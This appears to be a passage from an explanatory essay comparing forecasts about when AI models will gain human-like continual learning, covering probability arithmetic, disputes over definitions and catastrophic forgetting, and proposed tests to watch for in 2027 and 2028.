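It is too early to choose between Kokotajlo's date and Patel's original one. Suppose each of them thought the breakthrough equally likely in every year until it came. Even odds over the 3.5 years to the end of 2028 then imply a chance of about 18% a year, and even odds over the 7.5 years to the end of 2032 imply about 9%. The chance of getting through the first 18 months without a breakthrough is

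0.5^(1.5 ÷ 3.5) ≈ 74% for Kokotajlo, and 0.5^(1.5 ÷ 7.5) ≈ 87% for Patel.

The lack of a breakthrough so far is therefore only about 1.2 times as likely under Patel's forecast as under Kokotajlo's. Even if none came by the end of 2028, the ratio would be only about 1.4. These figures assume that the chance of a breakthrough stays constant over time, but Kokotajlo expected it to come late in the period, after AI had sped up research. Without that assumption, the evidence so far for Patel's date is even weaker.

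### Disagreements about facts and about words

Some forecasters could agree on everything current systems do and still disagree about whether they learn, because they define learning differently. If notes and a long context made an assistant as useful as an experienced employee, Nathan Lambert could say this was the result he expects, in which models learn like people without a special method. But someone who defines continual learning as changing the weights could say the problem was still unsolved.

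People also differ in which systems they have in mind. Shibhansh Dohare, whose experiments demonstrated loss of plasticity, told Transformer that people who post about AI are often thinking only of language models, while many academics also mean robots, which face a far greater variety of situations. A method that made chatbots learn well might satisfy the first group but leave most of the second group's problem unsolved.

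Hourly releases are a poor definition because they measure how often a company ships updates rather than how much the model learns. Cursor Tab came close to hourly releases in 2025, but it mainly learned when not to make a suggestion.

The factual disagreements are more useful because experiments could settle them. One is whether a single model can absorb thousands of small updates. According to 张, O'Neill said that ordinary fine-tuning and self-distillation both cause catastrophic forgetting after a few hundred small updates aimed at one company or task. Reinforcement learning changes the weights less, so it preserves more of the model's general ability but also teaches it less. Millidge said that a model trained indefinitely from the same base eventually stops improving, which is why developers keep starting again with a new base.

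Hourly releases would mean 8,760 updates a year. If O'Neill's limit also applies to shared models, developers would have to overcome it before the three researchers' forecast could come true in any useful sense.

People also disagree about whether models have become better learners. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues that developers have mostly improved the training data, while the amount a model learns from each example may have changed little. He and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, later ran a study combining data sets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress in *pretraining* (the first and largest stage of training) than better designs did.

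If Patel is right about this, human-like learning by 2028 would require a break from the trend. Kokotajlo expects automated AI research to cause one, but Erdil thinks that is unlikely within three years. Kokotajlo and Patel also disagreed mostly about this in 2025. Patel has since moved much closer to Kokotajlo's view, although he still thinks models lack basic learning abilities. He points out that data improved mainly through better filtering and artificial examples, which is work that AI researchers do and that AI might therefore take over.

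### Signs to watch for in 2027 and 2028

**A general model that changes every week.** The clearest sign would be an assistant whose shared weights change at least weekly because of varied work, with gains that last. A developer could test for this by comparing the January version with the December version on new tasks from several occupations and on old tests that would reveal forgetting. A third copy should get the same amount of extra training on prepared tasks, to show how much of the gain came from use. If such a model appeared by the end of 2027, Patel's picture from June 2026 would be largely right.

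A firm could test whether an agent learns from its work by comparing it with a fresh copy of the same model that has all the firm's written instructions. Both would do the same new work after the agent had been there for three, six and twelve months, and the agent would pass if it did better than the fresh copy. A steady lead would mean that the agent had learned something useful and then leveled off, while a growing lead would mean that it was still learning. Patel's video editor would pass this test. If agents passed it in many kinds of office work by the end of 2028, Kokotajlo's forecast from 2025 would have come true.

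An easier version would use video games that no model has seen. Patel suggests measuring general progress by how quickly an AI masters a new game, and Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any game on the Steam store in 2027. The number of hours an AI needs to play would be more informative than its final score, although an AI that learns a game quickly might still forget it afterwards.

At one update every five hours, a model would reach its thousandth update in about seven months. If it were still improving then and had kept its old abilities, so that developers didn't have to replace it, O'Neill's and Millidge's warnings would apply less widely than they think. If developers had to start from a new base model every few months, people would still be supplying many of the large improvements.

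When a developer releases a better shared model, a firm that has trained its own branch has to decide whether to keep paying for that branch. If many firms kept and retrained their branches through two or three such releases because the branches still beat the newest shared model at the firms' own work, that would be the best evidence so far for a large population of separate learners. If most firms dropped their branches after the first release, that would suggest that local experience helps less than general improvement, and a few pooled learners would probably handle most tasks.
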